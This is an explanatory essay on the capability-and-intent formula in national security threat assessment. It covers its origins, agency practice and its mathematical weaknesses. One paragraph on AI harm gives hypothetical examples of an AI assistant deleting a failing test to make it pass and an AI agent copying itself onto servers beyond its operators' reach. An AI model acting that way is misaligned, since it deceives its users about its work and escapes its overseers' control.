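# Capability and intent in national security threat assessment, and how the model fits autonomous AI

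## Where the capability-and-intent formula comes from

A threat assessment is a written judgement about who might do a country harm, by what means and how soon. Intelligence analysts write most of them, to help ministers, military planners and police officers make decisions. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which the government set up in 2003 with staff from sixteen departments and agencies, sets the national threat level for international terrorism. Other assessments cover the years ahead. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on how British, American and Australian agencies judge danger, quotes one from 1971. In it, Australia's Defence Committee judged it very unlikely that any Indonesian government would, in that decade, develop the capability or the intention to mount a serious attack on the Australian mainland. The committee expected years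 of warning if this changed. A government that believes such a finding can delay buying ships and raising battalions.

Most of these assessments are based on judgements of an actor's capability and intent. Capability is what the actor can do with its skills, tools, resources and access. Intent is its aim or willingness to cause a particular harm. Practitioners often define threat as capability times intent, so an actor that lacks either one poses no threat. The formula suits a hostile army, and people have since extended it to terrorists and hackers. It is much less clear what to enter for intent when an AI system causes harm that no person wanted.

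### Singer's equation

The multiplication sign has a traceable author. In March 1958 J. David Singer, an American political scientist, published "Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. On the fifth page of the article he wrote:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

People who repeat the equation usually drop "perception" and "estimated", but both words mattered. Singer used it to explain why officials who feel responsible "for the protection of the nation from outside enemies" feel threatened, not to measure how much danger they were in. His description would still fit a government that overcounted a rival's missiles and misread its leaders. Vandepeer calls the form "quasi-mathematical" and does not claim that analysts put numbers into it.

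Singer applied the idea to how American officials saw the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Egypt. Britain had what he called a "formidable military establishment", and by 1958 it also had nuclear weapons. American officials still did not see Britain as a threat, because they did not think it intended to attack the United States.

The formula was hard to apply to the Soviet Union because the estimates of capability and intent were not independent of each other. Singer held that each leadership "will interpret the other's military capability as evidence of military intent". He attributed this to caution, since officials who wrongly assume good will may lose the country. They therefore assume hostility and treat the other side's weapons as proof of it.

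An arsenal therefore counts twice, as capability and as evidence of intent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government scores its rival 2 for capability and 2 for intent, and multiplies them to get a threat score of 4. If the rival doubles its bomber force and the intent score stays the same, the threat score rises to 8. If officials also take the new bombers as a sign of worse intentions and double the intent score, it rises to 16. The government arms in response, and the rival reasons about it in the same way.

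The dilemma in Singer's title is that arms raise tension and tension keeps governments armed, so it does little good to tell them to wait for better relations before they disarm. On his premises, disarmament, which he defined as "the reduction of a nation's military capabilities", would lower both estimates at once. Singer concluded that governments should hand their weapons to the custody of the United Nations rather than dismantle them or turn them to other uses. In 2016, Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traced an adage she knew from her work as a defence analyst to the middle of this argument.

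Nobody adopted the plan. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat instead fell to zero when the Soviet Union collapsed and the intent disappeared. Zero overstates the drop, but she is right that the estimate of intent changed. Western officials stopped expecting an attack even though thousands of warheads remained.

### How a description became a working rule

The pairing of capability and intent predates Singer. The historian Michael Goodman describes early British intelligence as purely military. It studied enemy forces but not political intentions, and this started to change only in the mid-1920s. Vandepeer finds a 1928 British paper that assesses both Germany's capability and its intent, and a 1936 American manual, Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence*, that weighs capabilities against intentions on the battlefield.

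By the early Cold War, intelligence agencies commonly assessed threats in terms of capabilities and intentions. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee titled its 1947 survey of the Soviet Union *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*. In November 1950 the CIA set out to estimate Soviet "capabilities and intentions", with a view to judging when Moscow might be ready for general war. The allies also read each other's work. London's annual survey, some seventy pages long, went to Washington word for word, which must have reinforced their shared vocabulary. In Vandepeer's view, Singer's paper memorably stated what the agencies already did, and nobody can now determine how much influence the paper itself had.

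People later used the equation to make a different claim. In 1998 Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, wrote that "a threat consists of capabilities multiplied by intentions". His version leaves out perception and estimates, so it defines the threat itself, whereas the earlier equation described what officials believed. It also implies that the threat is zero if either capability or intention is zero, an inference that has problems of its own.

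Glen Segell, another writer on intelligence, attributes the rule's persistence to its past success and its simplicity. New analysts learn the method quickly, which helps because agencies lose staff all the time. The same terms also appear in law. The US National Security Act, as amended, defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, and Australia's parliament has used almost the same phrase. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 instead refers to "actions or intentions" and does not mention capability, though British agencies went on assessing both capability and intent.

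The formula was developed to assess states. After the attacks on New York and Washington in 2001, Bali in 2002 and London in 2005, the American, Australian and British governments applied it to groups without a territory or an army. The White House wrote in its 2002 homeland security strategy that terrorist organisations had the "will and capability" to attack. British officials explained in 2006 that they set terrorism threat levels partly on "what is known about terrorist intentions and capabilities". Investigators of intelligence failures used the same two criteria. Philip Flood, who reviewed Australia's intelligence agencies in 2004, concluded that they should have known more before December 2001 about the "terrorist capabilities and intentions" of Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the Bali bombing.

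Vandepeer objects that the rule assumes analysts already know a terrorist exists, which is the hardest thing to establish about him. All states are known, but in 2007 Jonathan Evans, then head of the British security service MI5, said there were probably as many people connected with terrorism whom his service did not know about as people it did. An analyst cannot estimate the intent of someone nobody has noticed. This is a strong objection to using the formula to find enemies, but a weaker one to using it to rank those an agency has already found, which is how threat assessors mostly use it.

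Cyber security specialists adopted capability and intent with little change. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the federal government, grades attackers in its Cyber Prep framework by capability, intent and targeting. Targeting means how narrowly and persistently they go after a particular organisation. MITRE says intelligence analysts also use this approach. SANS, a training organisation, has analysts score the two factors that Singer used to explain how officials come to feel afraid. For intent, they score an actor's willingness to attack, then subtract points for whatever might hold it back: none if diplomatic relations are strained, one for moderate relations and some economic dependence, and two for strong ties with the United States. For capability, they assess the evidence that the actor can carry out each type of attack.

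Many practitioners add a third term, opportunity, meaning the access or circumstances that let an actor use its capability against a particular target. A contributor to the trade publication SecurityWeek learned the three terms from rules of engagement that forbade engaging anyone who had not displayed all three, and later applied this "Threat Triangle" to intelligence work. Bomb-disposal teams use the same terms. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) has a "threat triad" of intent, capability and opportunity, which staff use to draw up a summary of the improvised bombs they expect to find. This helps with practical choices, such as whether to feel ahead for tripwires.

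Detectives use a similar formula, means, motive and opportunity, but they use it to find a suspect for a crime that has already happened, whereas a threat assessor is trying to judge one that has not. There is some disagreement about where opportunity belongs. MITRE counts it as part of capability, but it could as easily count as a fact about the target, as when a householder leaves a door unlocked and a burglar can walk in.

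### Threat, hazard, vulnerability and risk

Risk analysts have a separate word for the householder's side of this. A vulnerability is a weakness in the target that lets a source of harm do damage. A threat is a possible source of harm, usually an actor with capability and intent. A hazard is a source of harm that has no hostile purpose, such as a flood, a pandemic or an equipment failure. Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be, and analysts often write it as a product:

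Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Capability and intent fill only the first place in this larger equation, so that the whole of it reads:

Risk = (Capability × Intent) × Vulnerability × Consequence

Vandepeer identifies much the same limit by a different argument. He distinguishes the actor who threatens, the "referent" (whoever or whatever is in danger) and the analyst who judges the actor to be a threat to the referent, and he observes that the conventional model deals only with the actor. A minister who has read an excellent account of a group's skills and aims still does not know whether the power station has a fence, or how many homes would lose electricity if the station were knocked out.

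Greenhough treats threat and risk as more or less interchangeable, and compares Singer's equation with a common formula in which risk is the probability of an event times its impact. Both formulas multiply two estimates, but the estimates do not correspond one to one. Intent mainly affects probability, while capability affects both probability and impact, because a better-armed attacker is more likely to succeed and can do more damage when it does. Distinguishing threat from risk is also useful in practice, since a government that hardens its ports against a hostile neighbour lowers the risk even though the neighbour remains as well armed and hostile as before.

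The first term in the risk equation can be a hazard instead of a threat. An engineer assessing a dam multiplies the frequency of floods of a given height by the chance that the dam fails and by the damage downstream. The wider equation therefore works without intent, provided that the likelihood can be estimated from something else.

People who study harm from AI sort it by how it comes about. In misuse, people use an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of convincing letters from a bank. In misalignment, an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not want. For example, a programmer asks an AI assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant deletes the test. In loss of control, an AI system operates outside human control, and regaining control is difficult or impossible. For example, an AI agent might copy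 itself onto servers that its operators can neither find nor shut down. Misuse is the only one of the three that always involves a person whose intent an analyst can assess.

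## How analysts estimate an adversary's capability and intent

Analysts rarely find one document that sets out what an adversary can do and what it intends to do, so they piece together both estimates from many sources. Herbert Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), lists the usual ones: reconnaissance photographs, intercepted signals, agents' reports, the adversary's documents, its leaders' speeches, and forensic work on past attacks. Lin, then chief scientist of the computing board at the US National Research Council, holds that judgements about intent are generally more tentative than judgements about capability.

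### Estimating capability

Military analysts start assessing a foreign army by counting its forces. They compile an "order of battle", a record of the army's strength, composition, tactics and training. Tanks and aircraft are well suited to counting because they are mass-produced and more or less identical. Armies also keep them at known bases and have to take them out for exercises, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts can fill some of the gaps from their own side's experience. Lin points out that no plausible enemy tank crosses rough ground at 100 miles an hour, and no fighter jet flies at Mach 5.

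Analysts assess an adversary's personnel as well as its equipment. An air force with 200 jets and 60 trained pilots cannot fly all its jets at once, so analysts watch how often crews train and how well they perform. They consider finance because wars use up fuel, ammunition and spare parts. They also consider access, which varies with the adversary. An invading army needs roads, ports or a shared border, while a hacker may need only an employee's password.

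Analysts also estimate lead time, which is how long the adversary would need to acquire whatever it lacks. A state that wants a nuclear bomb must first enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and the plants for either take years to build. An analyst who is confident that the state has no such plant can tell a minister that it will not build its own bomb this year. Australia's 1971 judgement about Indonesia relied on the same reasoning. Lead time is also the main reason analysts regard capability as steadier than intent, since a government needs far longer to build a navy than to change its mind.

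Software weakens most of these methods. Anyone can copy a cyber-weapon at no cost, so counting copies doesn't measure capability, and its developers can improve it far faster than a factory can improve a tank. Outsiders also cannot tell what it does without inspecting its code. Lin's example is the Slammer worm of January 2003, which infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A fault in its random number generator kept it from spreading further, and nobody could have known about that fault without inspecting the code.

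Lin doubts that counting trained hackers instead would help much, because the best programmers are more than ten times as productive as the worst, and an attack's strength depends on the best. It is also unclear whom to count. He cites a report of "patriotic hackers" in China who may serve the state's interests without coordinating closely with it. Analysts also cannot watch an adversary's exercises if it holds them on its own networks.

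### Estimating intent

Intent is difficult to define. The political scientist Robert Jervis defines a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies. These are seldom worked-out plans, and he adds that an actor may not know in advance how it will behave. Analysts can therefore spend months looking for a decision that nobody has made. In a 1980 report on the subject, summarised by the Nautilus Institute, Frank Stech wanted analysts to distinguish intentions from motivations, goals and capabilities. For example, a government may resent losing a province and want it back without intending to invade.

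*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, divides states into three kinds. Expansionist states are determined to gain power, and status quo states want only to keep what they have. Opportunistic states would welcome a gain but do not pursue it when they expect to lose a lot by trying. An opportunistic state's intent depends partly on how well its neighbours defend themselves, so an analyst cannot estimate it by studying that state alone.

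What leaders say is the easiest evidence to get, but it is also easy to fake. A peaceful government and one preparing for war can make the same speech without giving anything up, which is why theorists call such statements "cheap talk". Written doctrine is a better guide to how an army expects to fight, although general staffs also draw up plans for wars they never expect. Intercepted messages are useful because their authors did not write them for the analyst, but an adversary who suspects that someone is listening can plant false ones or go quiet. A well-placed agent may report what a leader said in a closed meeting, though agents can lie or miss the meeting that mattered. Past conduct is informative as long as the same people are in charge and want the same things.

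Many theorists put most weight on costly actions. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if it requires the state to spend significant resources it cannot recover, or if it severely limits what the state can do later. She examines three kinds: joining or leaving binding international institutions, intervening in weaker states or withdrawing from them, and signing arms control agreements. A state that merely wants to look peaceful will find these hard to imitate. The same reasoning applies to preparations for war. Calling up reserves takes workers out of the economy, so a government would not usually do it for show.

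Analysts have little settled science to guide these estimates. *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) collects twelve essays on intent, written for American defence and intelligence officials. A Pentagon official wrote in the foreword that almost everyone agreed intent was essential, yet there was "no coherent body of research" on it. US military doctrine has described predictive analysis as vulnerable to missing information, deception and the "paradox of warning", in which a good warning may lead the defender to prepare and the attacker to call off the attack, making the warning look mistaken. The military scholar Gary Schaub interviewed intelligence officers, who regarded the work as more of an art than a science.

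### Two official schemes

Some agencies express these estimates as grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, published its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) for people who protect computer systems. The guide has separate scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Each scale has five grades, with corresponding scores from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 10. Accidents and equipment failures have a different scale. The top, middle and bottom grades for adversaries are as follows.

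| Grade | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (96–100, or 10) | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources; can keep up continuous, coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy a core function of the organisation | Persistently pursues one organisation, including particular employees and suppliers |
| Moderate (21–79, or 5) | Moderate expertise and resources; can carry out several successful attacks | Obtain or alter particular sensitive information, or disrupt systems, from a foothold inside them | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
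| Very low (0–4, or 0) | Very limited expertise and resources | Disrupt or deface systems, without worrying about detection | May have no particular target |

On the intent scale, an adversary at the top grade seeks to "undermine, severely impede, or destroy a core mission or business function", and one at the bottom seeks to "usurp, disrupt, or deface the organization's cyber resources". Even the bottom grade describes an attacker, so the scale has no grade for an actor that could do great damage but has no wish to, such as Britain in Singer's account of American threat perception. The scale measures how ambitious an attacker is, and analysts have to judge separately how likely an adversary is to attack at all.

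The scale also combines ambition with stealth. Attackers in the two lowest grades do not care whether anyone detects them, and those in the second-highest grade care a great deal. Those in the highest grade care only to the extent that exposure would interfere with their goals. This probably describes real hackers well, since spies need to stay hidden and saboteurs eventually do not. But an analyst who knows only that an intruder is careful knows something about its methods and may still know little about its goals.

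NIST lets organisations choose the formula or table for combining the scores, because they give the factors different weights. They can also adapt the scales, which may be wise because "moderate" covers more than half of the 100-point range. NIST also recognises that a defender's actions can make the scores out of date. It uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries' responses to new safeguards, in which they change some characteristic of their intent, for example by moving to a less protected target.

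Britain's terrorism threat level works the other way round. NIST grades each adversary, whereas British officials combine what they know about all of them into one public judgement of how likely an attack is. MI5's *Threat Levels* page lists four factors:

- available intelligence, which is often fragmentary and only rarely includes a specific and reliable warning;
- terrorist capability, including the methods the terrorists might use and the possible scale of an attack;
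- terrorist intentions, meaning their overall aims and the sorts of target they would consider;
- timescale, or how close an attack might be.

The five levels run from low, meaning "an attack is highly unlikely", to critical, meaning one is "highly likely in the near future". MI5 does not publish weights for the four factors, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how a particular level was reached. Ministers do not set the levels. When the level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain was lowered in 2018, the Home Secretary told Parliament that MI5 had made the decision independently, considering "factors such as capability, intent and timescale". The Cabinet Office's *Threat Levels* acknowledges that officials' information may well be incomplete.

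The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre most recently changed the UK national threat level on 30 April 2026, after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. It raised the level from substantial to severe, which means that an attack is highly likely. *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), the government's notice, also cites the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in the UK, which had been rising for some time, against a background of physical threats linked to foreign states. The level was still severe in June, according to the government's *Terrorism and national emergencies* page.

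The period that "highly likely" covers is less clear. Police Professional's *Forces on alert as terror threat level raised* (2026) defined severe as meaning an attack is highly likely "in the next six months", a phrase missing from the government's notice. The period matters to anyone who later checks the forecast. An attack within six months would support it, and six months without one would count somewhat against it. If no period is given, it is hard to say what would count as evidence either way.

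### Which term to trust

Some analysts and theorists infer intent from capability because capability is easier to observe. John Mearsheimer, the best-known advocate of offensive realism, argues that no world authority protects states from one another, so they must "assume the worst" about each other's intentions. On this view, a state is about as aggressive as its power allows, and a separate estimate of intent adds little. Charles Glaser makes the narrower claim that a military build-up, because it is expensive, can persuade an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. He treats weapons as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, a possibility for which Mearsheimer leaves much less room.

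People who assume the worst usually defend it as prudent, as the officials Singer described did. Lin reports that many analysts think they have a duty to show policymakers the worst harm they could face. He also describes less respectable pressures, such as policymakers' tendency to regard an assessment full of uncertainty as useless, which gives analysts a reason to sound surer than they are.

Worst-case analysis can be expensive. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photographs had shown how wrong earlier American guesses about enemy missiles had been. "We were building things that we didn't need to build," he said. Lin identifies a bias in worst-case analysis that helps explain such errors. Analysts assume that the adversary has every weapon it could have, that the weapons work perfectly, and that the people using them make no mistakes. They know their own side much better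 and expect it to perform as it usually does. As a result, the adversary will always look stronger when the two sides are evenly matched.

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and former CIA analyst, criticized this way of reasoning in 1978, when he listed ten fallacies common in estimating and imputing Soviet intentions. Analysts impute an intention when they assign it to an adversary because their own assumptions require it, instead of inferring it from evidence. One fallacy was the belief that Soviet capabilities were larger than deterrence required, which encouraged the conclusion that Moscow must want the surplus for a more threatening purpose. But the Soviet Union may have built a large arsenal because its planners were more cautious than American ones about how much was enough, or because its arms industry was good at getting orders.

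*Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), a conference paper that revisited Garthoff's list, added a practical objection. Measures that could deal with the worst case may fail against a lesser threat or do serious harm, so preparing for the worst is not necessarily safe, though its defenders tend to assume it is. The paper also suggested that the fallacy about surplus Soviet weapons needs some modification before it applies to terrorists.

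In *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish study of how agencies assess terrorism, Övet (2020) writes that states generally assumed their rivals' intentions were bad. In practice, they therefore calculated the threat from capability alone, although the formula also included intent. According to Övet, the United States and the Soviet Union did this to each other during the Cold War, with the spiralling effect that Singer had feared.

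Yarhi-Milo studied what officials had relied on to judge an adversary's intentions. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former decision-makers and intelligence officials. Her three cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She tested three explanations. The first is that observers judge intentions by changes in military capability. The second is that they judge by other costly actions, such as treaties and invasions. The third, her own "selective attention thesis", is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things.

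Agencies, she argues, put most of their resources into tracking an adversary's forces and become expert in them. When asked about intentions, which nobody can observe directly, they rely on that expertise. Leaders respond more to vivid, personal information, above all their impressions of the people they meet, and they interpret it according to their existing beliefs. An official who took office as a hawk may see a trick even in a concession that requires real sacrifice. She also contends, in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

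Evidence from the Carter years supported several readings of Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union was modernising its forces, and by 1980 or 1981 it would have the potential to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. In June 1979 it signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 2,250 delivery vehicles for strategic weapons. Six months later it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo finds that Carter and his two main advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, interpreted Soviet intentions largely through their own expectations, while the intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet forces. Within days of the invasion, Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office.

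The rival explanations had a better chance of holding in the other two cases. Germany rearmed so fast in the 1930s that changes in capability should have dominated British thinking, yet Neville Chamberlain returned from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made a series of concessions that required large sacrifices, which should have reassured every American observer if such actions were decisive. Yarhi-Milo concludes that the cases fit her thesis better than either rival. According to the article's published summary, support for the rivals is mixed, so she has not ruled them out.

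Her thesis also has an advantage in this comparison, because under it leaders can respond to whatever they personally find credible. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that it cannot predict when an observer will change his mind, only how he is likely to differ from colleagues who started with other beliefs. In the Carter case, she finds that the agencies' behaviour fits the capability explanation as well as it fits her own. Her work is good evidence that agencies rely on capability when they estimate intent, but it doesn't show whether they should, because she deliberately does not ask whether anyone judged the adversary correctly.

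### Ukraine in 2022 and the 11 September attacks

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials judged its intent more accurately than its capability, although intent is supposed to be harder to estimate. From the autumn of 2021 they warned allies that Russia was preparing to attack. They had watched well over 100,000 troops gather near the border, and in January 2022 they reported that Russia was moving blood supplies there too, which would have been of little use in a bluff. Moscow denied any plan to invade. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and the invasion began six days later.

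General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He said his own services had thought that conquering the country would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were roughly right about the cost, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation.

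American officials did much worse on capability. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Russian columns stalled north of the city, short of fuel and food, and had withdrawn by early April. The order of battle had been roughly accurate, but it could not show how badly the army would coordinate and supply its units. Lin's criticism that analysts who leave skill out of the estimate have to assume the adversary will not blunder applies here. Part of the error was misjudging the Ukrainians. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who then ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question their will to fight.

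One war is not enough to overturn the view that capability is easier to judge than intent, but this one suggests that the view applies best to the parts of capability that satellites can photograph. Intent was also unusually visible in this case, because Russia had to assemble an invasion force in the open over several months.

Al-Qaeda's general intent was publicly known before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden had publicly declared war on the United States in 1996, and his followers had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The intelligence agencies did not know the targets, date or method of the planned attack.

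They also had little to count, because the attack took only nineteen men with knives, some of whom had learned to fly at American schools. The official commission on the attack put its cost at between $400,000 and $500,000. The most destructive weapons were hijacked American airliners. Lin cites the political scientist Robert Mandel, who describes a prevailing view that American intelligence had underestimated al-Qaeda's capability to carry out the attack. Mandel adds that worst-case planning became especially evident in the US government afterwards.

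Vandepeer, who also studied the Bali and London bombings, argues that such attacks show the conventional model is "too simplistic" for non-state groups. One of his main criticisms is that capability and intent both become intangible. Analysts have to use proxies and indicators instead of direct measures, and each proxy adds an inference that may be wrong. A group's fertiliser purchases, for instance, may be for bomb-making or for farming. Övet, who follows Vandepeer closely, compares Cold War assessment to filling in the missing pieces of a puzzle, such as the number of tanks and rockets and what the leader had said. Analysts have little information about a group that operates in secret and across borders, and they struggle to confirm what they have.

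Vandepeer also criticises applying the two terms after an attack. Once a bomb has gone off, investigators can always say that the bombers had both the capability and the intent, because the explosion proves it. That makes the model look more successful than it is. To be useful, the model should let analysts estimate capability or intent beforehand well enough to distinguish the bombers from the many others who talked about violence but never committed any.

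Övet is right about this, but he draws too sharp a line between states and non-state groups. Al-Qaeda ran training camps in Afghanistan that satellites could photograph, and some states have cyber-weapons that outsiders cannot inspect. Capability is tangible when it requires large equipment and many people. States usually need both to do serious harm, but small groups often do not. Övet still regards capability and intent as the main parameters in assessing a terrorist group.

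### What the methods assume about the adversary

Analysts using these methods assume that the adversary has a stable identity. A record of past conduct or a score on a scale is a guide to the future only if it still describes the same actor. States mostly meet this condition, since they have capitals, archives and armies that outlast their leaders. But armed groups split, merge and change their names, as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq did before becoming Islamic State.

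A second assumption is that the adversary acts for reasons people can understand. Analysts interpret a troop movement or a treaty by asking what they would have to want in order to do the same. Their answers depend on their theories. In Yarhi-Milo's example, officials who believe that leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home will take unrest in a rival country as a warning sign, while colleagues who reject the theory do not. The French error over Ukraine was of this kind, and it concerned a government that French officials had dealt with for decades.

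The methods also depend on communications that agencies can intercept or informers can pass on. People who plan an attack together have to talk to one another, and each new member is another possible leak. The methods work much less well against someone who acts alone and tells no one. The British government cited individuals and small groups as the main reason for the higher threat level in 2026.

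Finally, preparations have to take long enough for a government to notice a build-up and respond. Longer preparations also give an analyst who misses the first signs a chance to catch later ones. MI5 includes timescale among its factors because some attacks take years to plan and others come together quickly. An attacker who needs only a kitchen knife may give no warning.

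## What multiplying the two terms does, and where it misleads

Analysts usually combine their estimates of capability and intent by multiplying them, at least on paper. Multiplying involves assumptions about how the two terms work together.

### What the multiplication sign implies

If either capability or intent is zero, their product is zero, however large the other is. Each term also scales the other, so an extra point of capability adds as many points of threat as the actor has points of intent. A new missile battery therefore adds a lot to the threat from an enemy and nothing to the threat from a trusted ally. Lowering either term lowers the threat, which is why Greenhough reads Singer's equation as offering two ways to reduce it to zero, by acting on a rival's weapons or on its intentions.

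Taking a point off one term can lower the score more than taking a point off the other. An actor with capability 8 and intent 4 scores 32, which falls to 28 with one point less capability and to 24 with one point less intent. A government that took the arithmetic literally would therefore work on whichever term was already lower. That would be an odd choice unless a point of intent is about as hard to remove as a point of capability, and nobody knows how to compare the two.

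Analysts could instead add the terms, or require an actor to reach a minimum score on both. The table applies all three rules to invented actors scored out of 10, with a minimum of 3 for the threshold rule.

| Actor | Capability | Intent | Product | Sum | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily armed ally | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Furious amateur | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Competent hostile group | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | Yes |

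Multiplying the scores ranks the hostile group first, while adding them ranks it last. Addition lets a high score on one term make up for the absence of the other, so analysts would have to worry about Britain's nuclear weapons even though Britain has no hostile intent. Setting a threshold for each term keeps the idea that an attacker needs both, but it treats a group scoring 4 and 4 the same as one scoring 9 and 9 if both groups pass. A threshold therefore suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a soldier may open fire, better than decisions about whom to deal with first.

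Multiplication has an exact meaning if the terms are probabilities. If intent is the chance that an actor attempts an attack this year, and capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, their product is the chance of a successful attack. For example, an intent of 0.2 and a capability of 0.5 give a chance of 0.1. The formula works best with these definitions, but agencies seldom use them. NIST's intent scale, for example, measures ambition.

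### Grades are not quantities

One technical advantage of multiplying over adding is that changing the scale of either score doesn't change the ranking. In *Add or multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking options by several criteria, Tofallis warns that rankings based on sums can change markedly with how the analyst puts the scores on comparable scales. Suppose actor A has capability 5 and intent 1, and actor B has capability 2 and intent 3. A leads by 6 to 5 when the scores are added. If the analyst marks intent out of 50 instead of 5, the intent scores become 10 and 30, and B leads by 32 to 15. The products are 5 and 6 on the first scale and 50 and 60 on the second, so B leads both times.

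This only protects against a change of unit, and most threat scores are grades, which have no unit. Suppose an agency numbers five grades from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Actor A has the top grade for capability and the bottom one for intent, so it scores 5 × 1 = 5. Actor B has the second-lowest grade for capability and the middle grade for intent, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6 and ranks higher. The agency could just as well label the same grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Actor A would then score 16 × 1 = 16 and Actor B 2 × 4 = 8, which reverses the ranking even though nobody has learned anything new about either actor.

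The grades form an ordinal scale, which puts actors in order without showing how far apart they are. "Very high" is above "low", but no analyst has measured whether it means two and a half times as much capability or eight times as much. Multiplication uses those ratios, so the result depends on the numbers someone chose for the grades. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a test for this. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that we should use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between legitimate sets of numbers, such as lengths in inches and in centimetres. For ordinal grades, any numbers that rise in the right order are legitimate. The ranking of A and B fails the test because it can change when we switch from one such set to another.

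If one actor has higher grades than another for both capability and intent, its product is higher whatever increasing positive numbers are assigned to the grades. The grades alone are therefore enough to rank these two actors. When one actor is more capable and the other more hostile, the product only appears to settle which is the greater threat.

Even the rule that a zero in either term means no threat depends on how the grades are numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, no actor can score zero. NIST gives its lowest grade a score of 0, so an organisation that multiplied NIST's scores would find no threat from an expert hacker who wanted only to deface its website.

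Wide grades cause further problems. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 faults in risk matrices, grids that combine a grade for likelihood with a grade for impact. They include "range compression", where one grade covers very different cases, and "risk inversion", where the smaller risk gets the higher rank. NIST's broad middle grade could produce both. An adversary with 78 points out of 100 for both capability and intent is moderate on each, and scores 5 × 5 = 25. Another with 96 points for capability and 22 for intent, which is also moderate, scores 10 × 5 = 50, although the product of its points is only about a third as large. Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, which need data that threat assessors often lack.

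### Terms that depend on one another

According to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, replacing the grades with real probabilities would not be enough. His 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticises the wider risk formula, in which capability and intent together make up the threat term. It focuses on RAMCAP, a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used in deciding which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox objected that the numbers for each term are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added across targets, and that the scores cannot show how best to spend a defence budget, since a site may score high even if no affordable protection would make it safer.

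He also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Ignoring them can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. A depot has guards every other night. An attack would succeed nine times in ten on unguarded nights and one time in ten on guarded ones, so the depot's average vulnerability is 0.5. An attacker who watches the gate has a 0.2 chance of striking on any unguarded night and never strikes on a guarded one, so the average threat is 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.05, but the true average is 0.09 because every attack comes on an unguarded night. A second depot has a constant threat of 0.12 and a constant vulnerability of 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.06. The formula therefore ranks the second depot as more dangerous, although the first has the higher true risk.

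Cox found a similar weakness in risk matrices. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), he proved that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and that errors become more likely when probability and impact are correlated. When impact tends to fall as probability rises, a random ranking can do better than the matrix. The same problem could apply to threat assessment if the best-armed states are often the most reluctant to attack, because intent would then tend to fall as capability rises.

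Capability and intent are not independent either. Singer had noticed that estimates of the two are related, but actual capability and intent can also move together. An opportunistic state may start to want a province once it has the army to take it.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike floods, can also change what they do in response to a defender's risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably will not work. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he responded to it.

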